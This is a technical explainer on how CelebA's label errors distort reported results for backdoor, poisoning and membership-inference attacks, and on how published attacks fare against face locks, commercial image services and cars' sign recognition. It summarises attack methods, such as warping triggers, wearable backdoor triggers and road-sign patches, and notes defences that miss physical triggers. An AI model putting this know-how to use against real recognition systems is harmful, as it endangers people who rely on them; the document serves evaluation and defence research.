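CelebA's identity labels also contain errors. In *Dataset Cleaning*, Varkarakis and Corcoran (2020) searched for them with a face-recognition network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. The researchers scored each identity by its least similar pair of photographs and examined the worst 3%, or 310 identities. They found that 301 contained at least one photograph of someone else. The other nine contained only unusually varied pictures of the right person.

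Some identities had one or two stray photographs, some mixed two people, and some contained many people with no main one. Varkarakis and Corcoran removed the stray photographs, kept one person where there were two, and deleted the most confused identities. This removed 5,122 images (2.5%) and 181 identities, leaving 197,477 images of 9,996 people.

The number of deleted images, 5,122, only approximates the number of errors. Varkarakis and Corcoran deleted some correctly labelled photographs along with the confused identities. They also examined only the worst 3% of identities, 310 in all, and since 97% of those had errors, there are probably more errors just outside that group. Wu and colleagues found a few more when they checked 100 identities in the cleaned version. Varkarakis and Corcoran's method also compares photographs only within an identity, so it cannot detect one person listed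 under two identities. If such a person appeared in both the training and test sets, the official split would not keep people separate as intended.

### What can researchers do about the remaining errors?

Wu and colleagues released corrected labels only for Mouth Slightly Open (MSO). Researchers have looked for label errors in CelebA since at least 2018, when *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* compared the labels on different photographs of the same person. *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition* (Speth and Hand, 2019) presented an automatic search for mislabelled images. *Attention IoU* (2025) repeated the warning that attributes such as Big Lips and Heavy Makeup have inconsistent labels, while noting that CelebA remains one of the most widely used datasets for research on bias.

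Some newer methods try to train good models despite wrong labels. *DiffInf* (2026) looks for training examples that seem to disrupt learning and repairs them, whereas other methods remove them or reduce their influence. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) explicitly models how the errors arise, including, for example, the probability that a true label becomes false for a particular group. A network then learns to predict the correct label, and the error model converts its prediction into the label the dataset would show. Researchers need to know the error probabilities or estimate them from a small sample with both original and corrected labels. For CelebA, the MSO corrections provide such a sample.

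These methods improve training, but a researcher still needs correct test labels to measure how well the resulting model works. Most teams can hand-check a few hundred test images for each value of the chosen attribute, as Wu and colleagues did. For attributes such as Pointy Nose, they would first have to write a definition that two people can apply the same way.

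## How do CelebA's label errors affect measured attack results?

Backdoor researchers who use CelebA often combine three of its attributes into one eight-class task, CelebA-8. Two people labelling the same face would probably choose different classes almost a third of the time. One of the three attributes, Mouth Slightly Open, is labelled wrongly on about 15% of images. These errors hardly affect a reported attack success rate near 100%, but they make it much harder to interpret clean accuracy, small changes in it, and the claim that a poisoned image has a correct label.

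### Where CelebA-8 came from

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, created the task by joining Heavy Makeup, MSO and Smiling. Yang and colleagues give the formula for the class:

class = 4 × (Heavy Makeup) + 2 × (MSO) + (Smiling),

where each attribute counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A smiling face with heavy makeup and a closed mouth is therefore in class 4 + 0 + 1 = 5.

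Salem and colleagues described the three attributes as the most balanced in CelebA, meaning that true and false are about equally common. Smiling is true in 48.0% of the training images, according to *SwordBench* (2026), and Mouth Slightly Open is true in 48.3% of the whole dataset. The description doesn't fit Heavy Makeup very well. It is labelled true in only 40% of the duplicate photographs that Wu and colleagues collected, which makes it the seventh most balanced attribute in that sample, behind Smiling, Mouth Slightly Open, Wearing Lipstick, High Cheekbones, Male and Attractive. Balance is useful because a network can't score well by always giving the more common answer, but a balanced attribute can still have many wrong labels.

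Salem and colleagues acknowledged that the eight classes are not balanced. Class 0, which contains faces with no heavy makeup, a closed mouth and no smile, has 46,088 of the 162,770 training images, or 28%, compared with 12.5% if the classes were equal. One reason for the imbalance is that people often open their mouths when they smile.

Other researchers adopted the task and often repeated the reason for it. Nguyen and Tran credited Salem and colleagues in *WaNet* (2021) and called the attributes the "top three most balanced". Xia, Niu and colleagues did much the same in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021), as did Zhong, Qian and Zhang in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022). *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) followed *WaNet* in using eight CelebA classes, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026)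 used an eight-class CelebA task with only 100 images per class. Image sizes in these papers range from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, so even results on the same eight classes are not fully comparable.

Some researchers use other attributes. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) trained networks to recognise black, blond, brown and grey hair, with sunglasses as the backdoor trigger. These labels are not clearly more reliable, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about Brown Hair on 284 of 1,000 images and about Black Hair on 232.

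### How do errors in three attributes add up?

A CelebA-8 label is right only if all three attributes are right. The two annotators disagreed on 181 of 1,000 images for Heavy Makeup, 17 for MSO and 141 for Smiling. If these disagreements were independent of one another, the share of images that the annotators would put in different classes is

1 − (1 − 0.181) × (1 − 0.017) × (1 − 0.141) ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

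The disagreements may not be independent, since a face that is hard to judge for one attribute may be hard to judge for another. The share would be 18%, the figure for Heavy Makeup alone, if the disagreements overlapped as much as possible, and 34% if they never overlapped.

The same calculation gives a much lower figure for the duplicate photographs. CelebA's labels conflict in 249 of the 5,068 pairs for Heavy Makeup, 178 for Mouth Slightly Open and 196 for Smiling. If these conflicts were independent, about 12% of the pairs would have different CelebA-8 classes. The share could be from 5% to 12%, depending on how much the conflicts overlap.

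Neither figure is an error rate for CelebA's labels, because the first does not involve them and the second does not count mistakes that the labellers made on both copies.

Wu and colleagues changed about 15% of the Mouth Slightly Open (MSO) labels. Each change moves an image to another CelebA-8 class, so at least that share of the class labels is wrong under their definition of an open mouth, before counting any errors in Heavy Makeup or Smiling. The two new annotators agreed more often on MSO than on the other two attributes, so their agreement on an attribute did not show that its existing labels were right.

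### Why is clean accuracy only 79%?

WaNet's results illustrate the problem. The attacker trains a network with a backdoor and delivers it to a customer. The trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. Nguyen and Tran made it by choosing random shifts for a 4×4 grid of points and spreading them smoothly over the image. They applied this warp to 10% of the training images and gave them the target label. They applied other random warps to another 20% but kept those images' original labels, so that the network would respond only to the chosen warp.

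On CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. On CelebA-8, the ASR was almost the same, at 99.33%, but clean accuracy was only 78.99%. (The paper's text gives 79.77% instead.) Networks without a backdoor do no better on this task:

| Paper | Image size | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with the paper's backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | 64×64 | not in the results table | 78.99% | 99.33% |
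| Zhong and colleagues | 128×128 | 79.70% | 79.17% | 99.96% |
| Yang and colleagues | 64×64 | 79.49% | 79.24% | 100% |

The attack is therefore not what keeps accuracy near 79%. Salem and colleagues reached only about 70%, but they trained on 10,000 images.

Most of the gap between the two datasets comes from asking three questions at once. If a network answered each question correctly 94.15% of the time, WaNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right 0.9415³ ≈ 83% of the time. That accounts for about 11 of the 15 points. The rest requires only slightly worse performance on single attributes. Wu and colleagues' networks scored about 94% on the original MSO labels. With 92% on each of the other two attributes, the combined accuracy would be

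0.94 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.80.

We can use the duplicates to infer a minimum for how much of the remaining error comes from bad labels. If a network gives the same answer for both copies of a photograph and the copies have different labels, one of its answers must count as wrong. Between 5% and 12% of pairs have conflicting classes, so inconsistent labels would add at least 2.5 to 6 percentage points to such a network's measured error. This assumes that the duplicates are typical of the dataset.

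Mistakes that follow a pattern have a different effect, because a network can learn them. Wu and colleagues' networks trained on the original MSO labels scored at most 86% on the corrected ones. A CelebA-8 network must get MSO right to get the class right, so one trained on the original labels could hardly exceed 86% on corrected classes. If it scored 92% on each of the other two attributes, it would get about 72% of the classes right. The published 79% may therefore understate how well the network learned CelebA's labels, because some are inconsistent, and overstate how well it judges faces.

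### Does the attack success rate survive?

Researchers can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) without knowing the faces' true attributes. They use the labels only to choose the test images, leaving out those labeled as the target class. If the model classifies 99% or 100% of the remaining images as the target class, adding or removing some images because of label errors would barely change the ASR.

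An "all-to-all" backdoor is an exception. Its trigger raises the class number by one, so the network has to recognise that an image belongs to class 3 before it can send the triggered version to class 4. When Nguyen and Tran tried this, WaNet's ASR fell to 78.58% on CelebA-8 and 93.36% on CIFAR-10. Each figure is close to the network's clean accuracy, 78.73% on CelebA-8 and 94.43% on CIFAR-10. The lower ASR on CelebA-8 therefore probably reflects the difficulty of predicting the original label, not a weaker trigger.

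Low success rates are also hard to interpret, because a network that misclassifies 20.5% of ordinary images puts some of them in the target class by mistake. If it spread its mistakes evenly over the seven wrong classes, each class would receive about 3% of the images from the others, and a large class such as class 0 would probably receive more. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, three older attacks had success rates of 6% to 8% on CelebA-8 with class 0 as the target. The same three had success rates of only 0.4% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary mistakes would account for about 0.7%. These attacks may have failed to plant a backdoor on either dataset.

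Researchers can check this by applying the same trigger to an unpoisoned network. When Yang and colleagues did this with their own trigger, the network put only 0.01% of the CelebA-8 images in class 0. Ordinary mistakes would produce a far higher rate, so the trigger apparently makes an unpoisoned network less likely to choose class 0. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline separately for each trigger.

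Wrong labels in the training data could also make a backdoor easier to plant. In a clean-label attack, the trigger competes with the ordinary features of the target class, which already help the network predict the label. Those features are a less reliable guide when many labels are wrong, while the trigger always appears with the target label. Several attacks did much better on CelebA-8 than on CIFAR-10 with the same 20 poisoned images:

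| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on CelebA-8 |
|---|---|---|
| GenBound | 10% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 7% | 42% |
| COMBAT | 6% | 36% |
| Invisible Poison | 0.6% | 29% |

These increases are too large for ordinary mistakes to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that their own attack reached 100% on CelebA-8 because the trigger stands out against the smoother backgrounds of aligned faces. Both explanations are plausible, and training on the corrected MSO labels would help separate them because the backgrounds would stay the same.

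### Can a paper measure a small loss of accuracy?

Zhong and colleagues compared four backdoored networks with a clean one on CelebA-8 and found that the backdoored networks scored 0.5 to 0.6 points lower. They considered this difference negligible, and it is small enough that something other than the backdoors could have caused it.

Yang and colleagues compared ten attacks that each altered 20 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Average accuracy ranged from 78.24% to 80.40% across the attacks, with five averages above the clean network's 79.49% and five below. Altering 20 images is unlikely to improve a network by almost a percentage point, so much of this variation probably comes from the randomness of training. The range on CIFAR-10 was about half as wide. CelebA's label noise may be one reason, but accuracies near 80%, as on CelebA, also vary more from sample to sample than accuracies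 near 94%, as on CIFAR-10.

If the test labels were wrong at random, the errors would mostly make real losses in accuracy look smaller. With 15% of labels wrong, a true loss of 2 points would appear as about 1.7. The errors would lower the measured accuracy of both the clean and backdoored networks, so much of the effect would cancel out when the two are compared.

Patterned label errors can make an improvement look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose a backdoor defence had the side effect of teaching a network to judge mouths correctly. Measured against the original "Mouth Slightly Open" (MSO) labels, the defence would appear to reduce accuracy by eight or nine points, as training on corrected labels did for Wu and colleagues' networks. On CelebA-8, the apparent loss would be about seven points if performance on the other two attributes stayed at 92%.

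Salem and colleagues found that some backdoored networks were about two percentage points more accurate than the clean one. They attributed this to regularisation, meaning that backdoor training made the network less likely to fit accidental details. This is plausible for a network trained on only 10,000 images, especially if many of the labels are wrong. But higher accuracy on the original labels does not show that the network got better at recognising makeup, open mouths and smiles.

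Label errors may affect tests of backdoor detectors too. Xia and colleagues measured the distance between a network's internal representations of triggered images and of ordinary images in the target class. On CelebA-8, this distance was larger than the distance to the nearest other class in all 48 combinations of attack, network and layer, under all three distance measures. On CIFAR-10, this was true of only 19 combinations. The nearest class in CelebA-8 is probably unusually close, because neighbouring classes differ in only one attribute and wrong labels blur the boundary between them. The higher count on CelebA-8 may therefore not mean that backdoors are easier to find in face classifiers.

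### What does "clean label" mean when the label is wrong?

Clean-label attackers keep the original labels so that the poisoned images look correctly labelled, but on CelebA-8 a label may have been wrong before the attacker altered the image.

Yang and colleagues normally targeted class 0, which requires MSO to be false. The audit found that about 21% of MSO=false labels were wrong. If this rate applies to class 0, about four of the 20 images they poisoned would be expected to show an open mouth, and the chance that none did is about 1%. The attack still meets the formal condition because the attacker did not change the labels, but some poisoned images would look mislabelled to a careful inspector.

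These errors do not explain the attack's success. Yang and colleagues also targeted each of the other seven classes, and the attack success rate was 100% every time. Four of the eight classes require the Mouth Slightly Open attribute to be true, and only 1.6% of those labels were wrong in the audit.

More importantly, checking labels gives little protection on CelebA-8, even against a dirty-label attack. If an attacker adds 20 mislabelled images to class 0 and an inspector finds every wrong label in that class, about 9,700 of them would be accidental errors at the audit's error rate, and the poisoned images would make up only 0.2% of the wrong labels. In a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, with labels as accurate as those in the test set, there would be about 27 accidental errors, and the poisoned images would make up 43%. Keeping the original labels therefore helps an attacker avoid detection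 much more on CIFAR-10 than on CelebA-8.

### Are mislabelled images easier to identify as training data?

A network can predict a typical image's label from similar images. If the label is wrong and nothing else in the data supports it, the network can fit it only by memorising that image. Its output for that image then depends more on whether the image was in the training set, and membership inference attacks use this difference.

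Experiments on object images support this. Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to CIFAR-10, and the mislabelled ones were more exposed than pictures of objects outside the ten classes. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) replaced 10% of CIFAR-100's training labels with random wrong ones. This made the networks easier to attack, and raising the share of wrong labels made them even easier to attack.

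*Truth Serum* (2022) used deliberate label errors as an attack. Its experiment took 250 random CIFAR-10 images and added between one and 16 mislabelled copies of each to the training set. The copies push the network towards the wrong label, so its output changes noticeably if the correctly labelled original is also in the training set. The paper's poisoning attacks made membership inference 10 to 100 times more effective.

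About 250 to 620 of CelebA's 5,068 duplicate pairs accidentally have conflicting CelebA-8 classes, so training on one copy pulls the network away from the other's label. If both copies are in the training set, they may be easier to identify than most faces. This is an inference from the CIFAR-10 experiments, where conflicting copies were added deliberately.

A small number of exposed images can account for much of an attack's success. Suppose 5% of a training set has labels that the network must memorise, and an attack identifies 30% of those images but only 2% of the others. It then identifies 3.4% of the training set, and 44% of the images it identifies have labels the network had to memorise. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* confirmed that a small fraction of CIFAR-10 images is far more exposed than average, but it did not establish that wrong labels were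 the cause.

Not every wrong CelebA label should have this effect. The experiments used isolated or random errors, but many MSO errors follow a pattern that the network can learn from thousands of similar faces without memorising each one. A clearly smiling face labelled as not smiling is more likely to stand out. Researchers could test this by running the likelihood-ratio attack on a network trained with the original MSO labels and comparing the attack's success on images whose labels Wu and colleagues changed with its success on the rest.

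### Do the errors affect attacks that infer attributes?

In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to learn something about a person that the model's owner did not mean to reveal, such as the person's age group. Researchers who test this on CelebA can usually check the guesses only against the dataset's labels. About 2% of the Male labels are wrong, so an attack that always guessed a person's sex correctly would score about 98%. For the Mouth Slightly Open label, about 15% are wrong, and a perfect attack would score only about 85%.

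CelebA's Attractive label has no correct answer, so a high attack score on it would mean only that the attacker can predict how CelebA's labellers judged a face. That is a much smaller privacy loss than learning a fact about the person.

Other attacks infer a property of the whole training set. For example, a company might not want a competitor to learn that 80% of its customers are women. Suri and Evans tested such attacks on two CelebA tasks in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021). The attacker estimated the share of women in a smile detector's training data in one task, and the share of young people in the training data of a classifier that predicts whether a face is male or female in the other.

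The simplest attack compares the model's accuracy on two samples, for example one of mostly women and one of mostly men, and guesses that the training data resembled the sample with the higher accuracy. The strongest attack trains many models on data with known proportions of each group, then trains another network to infer from a model's internal numbers which proportion it was trained on.

Suri and Evans expressed the leak as the number of training records an attacker would have to see to do equally well. If α is the true share, this number is

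n = α × (1 − α) / (mean squared error of the estimate).

For the share of women, n was 10.6, so an estimate would typically be off by about 15 percentage points if the true share were 50%. For the share of young people, n was 5.1, so the typical error would be about 22 points. When the attacker only had to choose between two possible shares, the attack was right at least 75% of the time only if the two differed by at least 50 points for women and 60 points for young people.

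Label errors change these results because researchers use the labels to build training sets with the desired shares. If s is the share of images with a given label, u is the error rate among those images and v is the error rate among the rest, the real share is

s × (1 − u) + (1 − s) × v.

Wu and colleagues audited the labels and found that 0.2% of the faces labelled female and 4.2% of those labelled male were wrong. A training set that is 50% female by its labels is therefore about 52% female. The real difference in female share between two training sets is 0.956 (1 − 0.002 − 0.042) times the labelled difference. A labelled gap of 50 points is really about 48, which is too small a change to matter for an attack this imprecise.

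The Young label is less reliable, and its error rate is unknown. If 10% of its positive labels and 10% of its negative labels were wrong, a 60-point gap in the labels would correspond to a real gap of 48 points, and the attack would be slightly better at detecting real differences than the published result suggests. Label quality may have contributed to the weaker result for Young, but the two experiments also used different tasks and different amounts of data, so comparing them cannot show whether it did.

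### Which experiments could researchers repeat?

The corrected labels cover only MSO, so researchers can fully repeat experiments on that attribute but can only partly correct CelebA-8. They would replace the middle term of the class formula and leave out the few images without a corrected label. Errors in Heavy Makeup and Smiling would remain.

Anyone who still has a backdoored network can check how label errors affect its measured accuracy without retraining it, by running it on the official test images and scoring its predictions against both the original and the corrected MSO labels. If a defence appears to lower accuracy by two points on the original labels but not on the corrected ones, label errors probably caused the apparent loss. Retraining on corrected labels takes longer, but it would also test whether label noise makes CelebA-8 easier to poison and whether mislabelled faces are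 more exposed to membership inference.

The CelebA-8 experiments by Salem, Nguyen, Xia, Zhong and their colleagues all predate the corrected labels. Yang and colleagues ran their experiment afterward, but they used 162,770 training images, the number in the original dataset. The corrected version has 161,982. It is unclear whether anyone else has repeated a published attack on the corrected labels.

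A new experiment could also use Male instead of Heavy Makeup as the third attribute. The task would stay reasonably balanced, since 44% of the faces in the duplicate sample are labelled male. By the same independent calculation as before, two annotators would choose different classes for about 18% of images instead of 31%. The class labels would conflict in about 7% of duplicate pairs instead of 12%.

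## How does a benchmark classifier differ from a deployed system under attack?

In most experiments on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the attacker has to get past a single model, which receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. In a product, a camera and software change the image before it reaches the model, and further checks, or a person, may overrule the model's answer. When researchers tried published attacks on commercial image services and cars, most attempts failed, although a few attacks worked every time.

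### Following one photograph through a door lock

Suppose an attacker wants an office's face-recognition door lock to identify him as the director. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, he could set each of an image's 3,072 values, but at the door he can change only what is in front of the camera, such as his face, his clothes or a picture he holds up. Light, distance and angle also change the pixel values, often by much more than 8/255, so his disguise has to work across many slightly different photographs. Someone who uploads a file to a website doesn't have this problem, so benchmark results are a better guide to upload filters than to door locks.

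The lock's software may then compress and resize the photograph. Both steps can remove some of the fine changes that an evasion attack relies on, and the attacker usually doesn't know the settings. In his lecture slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to attack real systems. He listed new difficulties they would face with content filters, including an unknown image-processing pipeline, an unknown network and a limited number of queries.

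Next, a detector finds the face and cuts it out. CIFAR-10 and the aligned version of CelebA don't need this step. If a disguise stops the detector from finding a face, the attacker can't get through the door, but the same disguise would work for someone hiding from a surveillance camera.

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to put every picture into one of ten classes, even a picture of something outside those classes, such as a shoe. A face-recognition lock passes a cropped face to its recognition model and can reject the face if the model's confidence is below a threshold. An attack that makes an authorized person the most likely match, but with confidence below that threshold, would therefore count as a success on a benchmark but would not open the door.

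The lock may also check that a live person is present, and limit and log failed attempts. A receptionist may notice a man with a strange pattern on his forehead. In a benchmark test, attackers can usually try as often as they like, and there is no one present to notice them.

### Matching faces and classifying attributes

Deployed face recognition systems mostly match identities. A network turns a new photograph x into a list of numbers f(x) and compares it with the list for a stored photograph r. The system accepts the match if

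distance(f(x), f(r)) ≤ t,

where t is a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher t turns away fewer employees but lets in more strangers. The success of an attack depends on t, so a result for a face-matching product means little without the threshold and the rate at which ordinary strangers pass.

Many CelebA experiments classify attributes rather than match faces, and have no match threshold. A backdoor that assigns every face with the trigger to one CelebA-8 class does not show that an attacker could make a face-matching system mistake one person for another. CelebA also contains celebrity portraits, while a face-recognition lock uses frames from a fixed camera.

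Poisoning also works differently in a matching system, which can add a new employee by storing one more list of numbers, without retraining the network. An attacker who tampers with the office's staff photographs might replace the director's stored picture, but he would plant a backdoor in the network only if somebody trained it on those photographs. Otherwise he would have to tamper with the manufacturer's training data.

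Some commercial services do classify attributes, and researchers have tested attacks on them.

### Attacks on four commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, which return labels with confidence scores for each picture a customer sends. The researchers had no access to the models, so they used transfer attacks. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack algorithm, each on the same 200 photographs. One task used ten ImageNet classes, and the other was to classify faces as male or female. Google's service did not offer the second task.

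Mao and colleagues used photographs 512 pixels square for the object task because commercial image-recognition services may not give meaningful answers to images as small as CIFAR-10's. The services' labels also didn't always match the test's classes. When they sent Amazon's service a picture of the digit zero, its answers included Text, Number and Symbol, each with a score above 96%. These are all correct, but they would count as mistakes in a test where the only accepted answer was "zero". The researchers therefore decided by hand which of each service's labels fitted each class. They ignored labels scoring below 50% at Google and Amazon, and below 10% at Alibaba and Baidu, whose services tend to give lower scores.

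The table gives averages over the attacks that used ResNet surrogates. In the first column of results, an attack succeeded if no remaining label fitted the photograph. The second column shows how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | Correct object label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
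| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random. They also include ordinary mistakes, because a photograph that the service would have mislabelled anyway counts as a successful attack. Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the companies by these figures, partly because of the thresholds. A threshold of 10% leaves more labels in the answer, so the correct one is more likely to be among them.

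The choice of service explained about 64% of the variation in how often the correct object label went missing, so an attack's average over all four services would describe any one of them poorly.

Some laboratory findings about transfer attacks held on the commercial services, and others did not:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Attacks that change the image in one step transfer better than those that take many | Held |
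| Attacks rarely make another model give one particular wrong label | Held in part; 3% to 10% of answers included that label |
| A larger limit on the change to each value helps the attack | Held in part; the Euclidean length of the whole change mattered much more |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Did not hold; a medium-sized network was sometimes best |
| Surrogates of one design, called VGG, transfer best | Did not hold; no design was best throughout |
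| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores helps | Did not hold in many cases; the gap between the probabilities was a better guide |

The 3% to 10% in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mao and colleagues tested whether the rate was above zero. A service that returns several labels may include the "wrong" one for the original photograph too, so the rate for the original photographs would be a fairer baseline.

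The first row matters to anyone choosing an attack from a benchmark. A simple one-step attack removed the correct object label about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack did. Lorenz and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack's very small changes are hard to detect, but these changes apparently often fail to fool a different model. An attacker without access to the model may therefore have to choose between an attack that is hard to detect and one that is likely to work.

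Even random noise worked fairly well. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the brightness range, about 26 steps out of 255, and tried up to 1,000 random patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The correct label was then missing from the results 39% of the time at Google, 37% at Baidu, 25% at Alibaba and 17% at Amazon. Those rates are higher than the averages for the attacks in the table, but the noise is more than three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 attacks. Some of the failures may only show that the services label noisy pictures poorly.

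The companies may have replaced their models since 2022. The results also provide little evidence about multimodal models, which answer questions about an image in free text. The answer depends on the question as well as the image, so researchers would have to test different questions and decide which answers count as wrong.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. This showed such attacks were possible, but it took a test on several cars to indicate how often they work.

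In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They placed printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to keep the cars from recognising them. They made the patches by running three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five car-sign pairs to test with each attack and surrogate model, or 30 combinations in total. The team drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

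| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 6.7% of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best laboratory result failed on every car, even though its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. The two combinations that worked hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives, but that car still recognised speed limit signs.

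Three drives per combination are too few to measure a success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of scoring 100% over three drives, and one that works 63% of the time has the same chance of scoring 0%. The pattern across 30 combinations is more convincing than any single score of 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks because the developers had not released their code, but on the surrogates the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better.

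They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is optimistic because it counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four.

One likely reason for the low success rate is that three of the four cars stored the signs they detected. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been, and these three cars still responded as if it were there. To work on these cars, a patch must hide the sign whenever the car could detect it, because a single detection is enough.

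A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. The chance of hiding a real sign, and the chance of making the car register a fake one, are

hiding: pⁿ, and faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sign memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one, because the car needs to detect a sign only once to remember it. If the car has ten chances to detect a sign, a patch that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of drives, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time registers on 65% of drives. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

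Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that the two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably also contributed.

### Everyday objects as backdoor triggers

Backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 usually add the trigger to the image file. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used wearable objects instead. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven triggers: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They then trained the last layers of networks already trained on faces to recognise the ten people. They used a dirty-label attack with one of the ten as the target.

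With 25% of the training photographs poisoned, six of the triggers had an attack success rate between 94% and 100% on all three networks, except that white tape reached only 81% on one of them. Earrings reached only 58% to 85% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The networks relied most on the middle of the face, so triggers at its edge worked badly. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on one network rose from 69% to 99%.

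A poisoning rate of 25% is more than 600 times the rate in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, but the training set here had only about 428 clean photographs. The attacker therefore needed about 143 poisoned photographs, compared with 20 in Yang and colleagues' attack. The experiment does not show how many poisoned photographs an attacker would need in a training set of millions.

Some other findings favor the attacker. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs, and the sunglasses and bandana still worked well as triggers. When they trained networks on photographs with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, real ones set off the backdoor. In another test, they added 65 public figures to the ten volunteers and made one of the public figures the target. The attacker could alter only the volunteers' photographs, but the success rate was still 97% or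 more for four of the six triggers, 85% for dots and 68% for white tape.

Four defences that had worked on digital triggers did poorly on physical ones. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change to images that makes a model assign them all to one class, found no backdoor in the models with a bandana or tattoo trigger. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual training images, found only 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, and removing these and retraining hardly reduced the attack's success. A defence's success on digital CIFAR-10 triggers is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a physical trigger such as sunglasses.

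*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) proposes testing a suspect network with a collection of common accessories. The approach suits the problem, but an attacker could choose a trigger that isn't in the collection.

These experiments are much closer to an attack on a real door lock than tests that put a pattern in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image, but they still lack parts of a deployed system. The networks chose from a fixed list of people and could not reject a stranger. A common object such as sunglasses would also trigger the attack by accident, and somebody would probably notice before long that the lock was identifying every visitor in sunglasses as the director.

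### How much access do attackers have?

Companies rarely publish details of their AI systems, so for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed people who build them. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in at least part of an anonymous questionnaire about their work with AI. The researchers compared the answers with what six types of attack require, including evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing and membership inference.

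Every type of attack was possible against at least some of the systems. But a full-access evasion attack requires outsiders to both obtain the model and send it inputs, which they could do in only 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, outsiders could send inputs but not see the model. Of the participants, 6.6% said that outsiders had access to the training data and 71.6% said that they did not.

Even when outsiders can send inputs to a deployed system, they may not be able to send enough for a published attack to work. The table compares the query limits that participants reported with the number of queries that attacks in earlier surveys needed.

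| Queries | Evasion papers without model access (of 11) | Model-stealing papers (of 40) | Practitioners allowing this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems. Reducing the number of queries to 100 would raise this only to about 29%, because most companies allow either very few queries or as many as the user wants. An attack would have to work with far fewer than 100 queries to reach many more systems.

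Poisoning research has a similar mismatch with practice. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, and about 30% took none. However, outsiders may be able to alter public data before a company collects it, as the research on expired web domains showed. Of the practitioners, 48.1% started from someone else's model and trained it further, so an attacker could try to plant the backdoor in that model instead.

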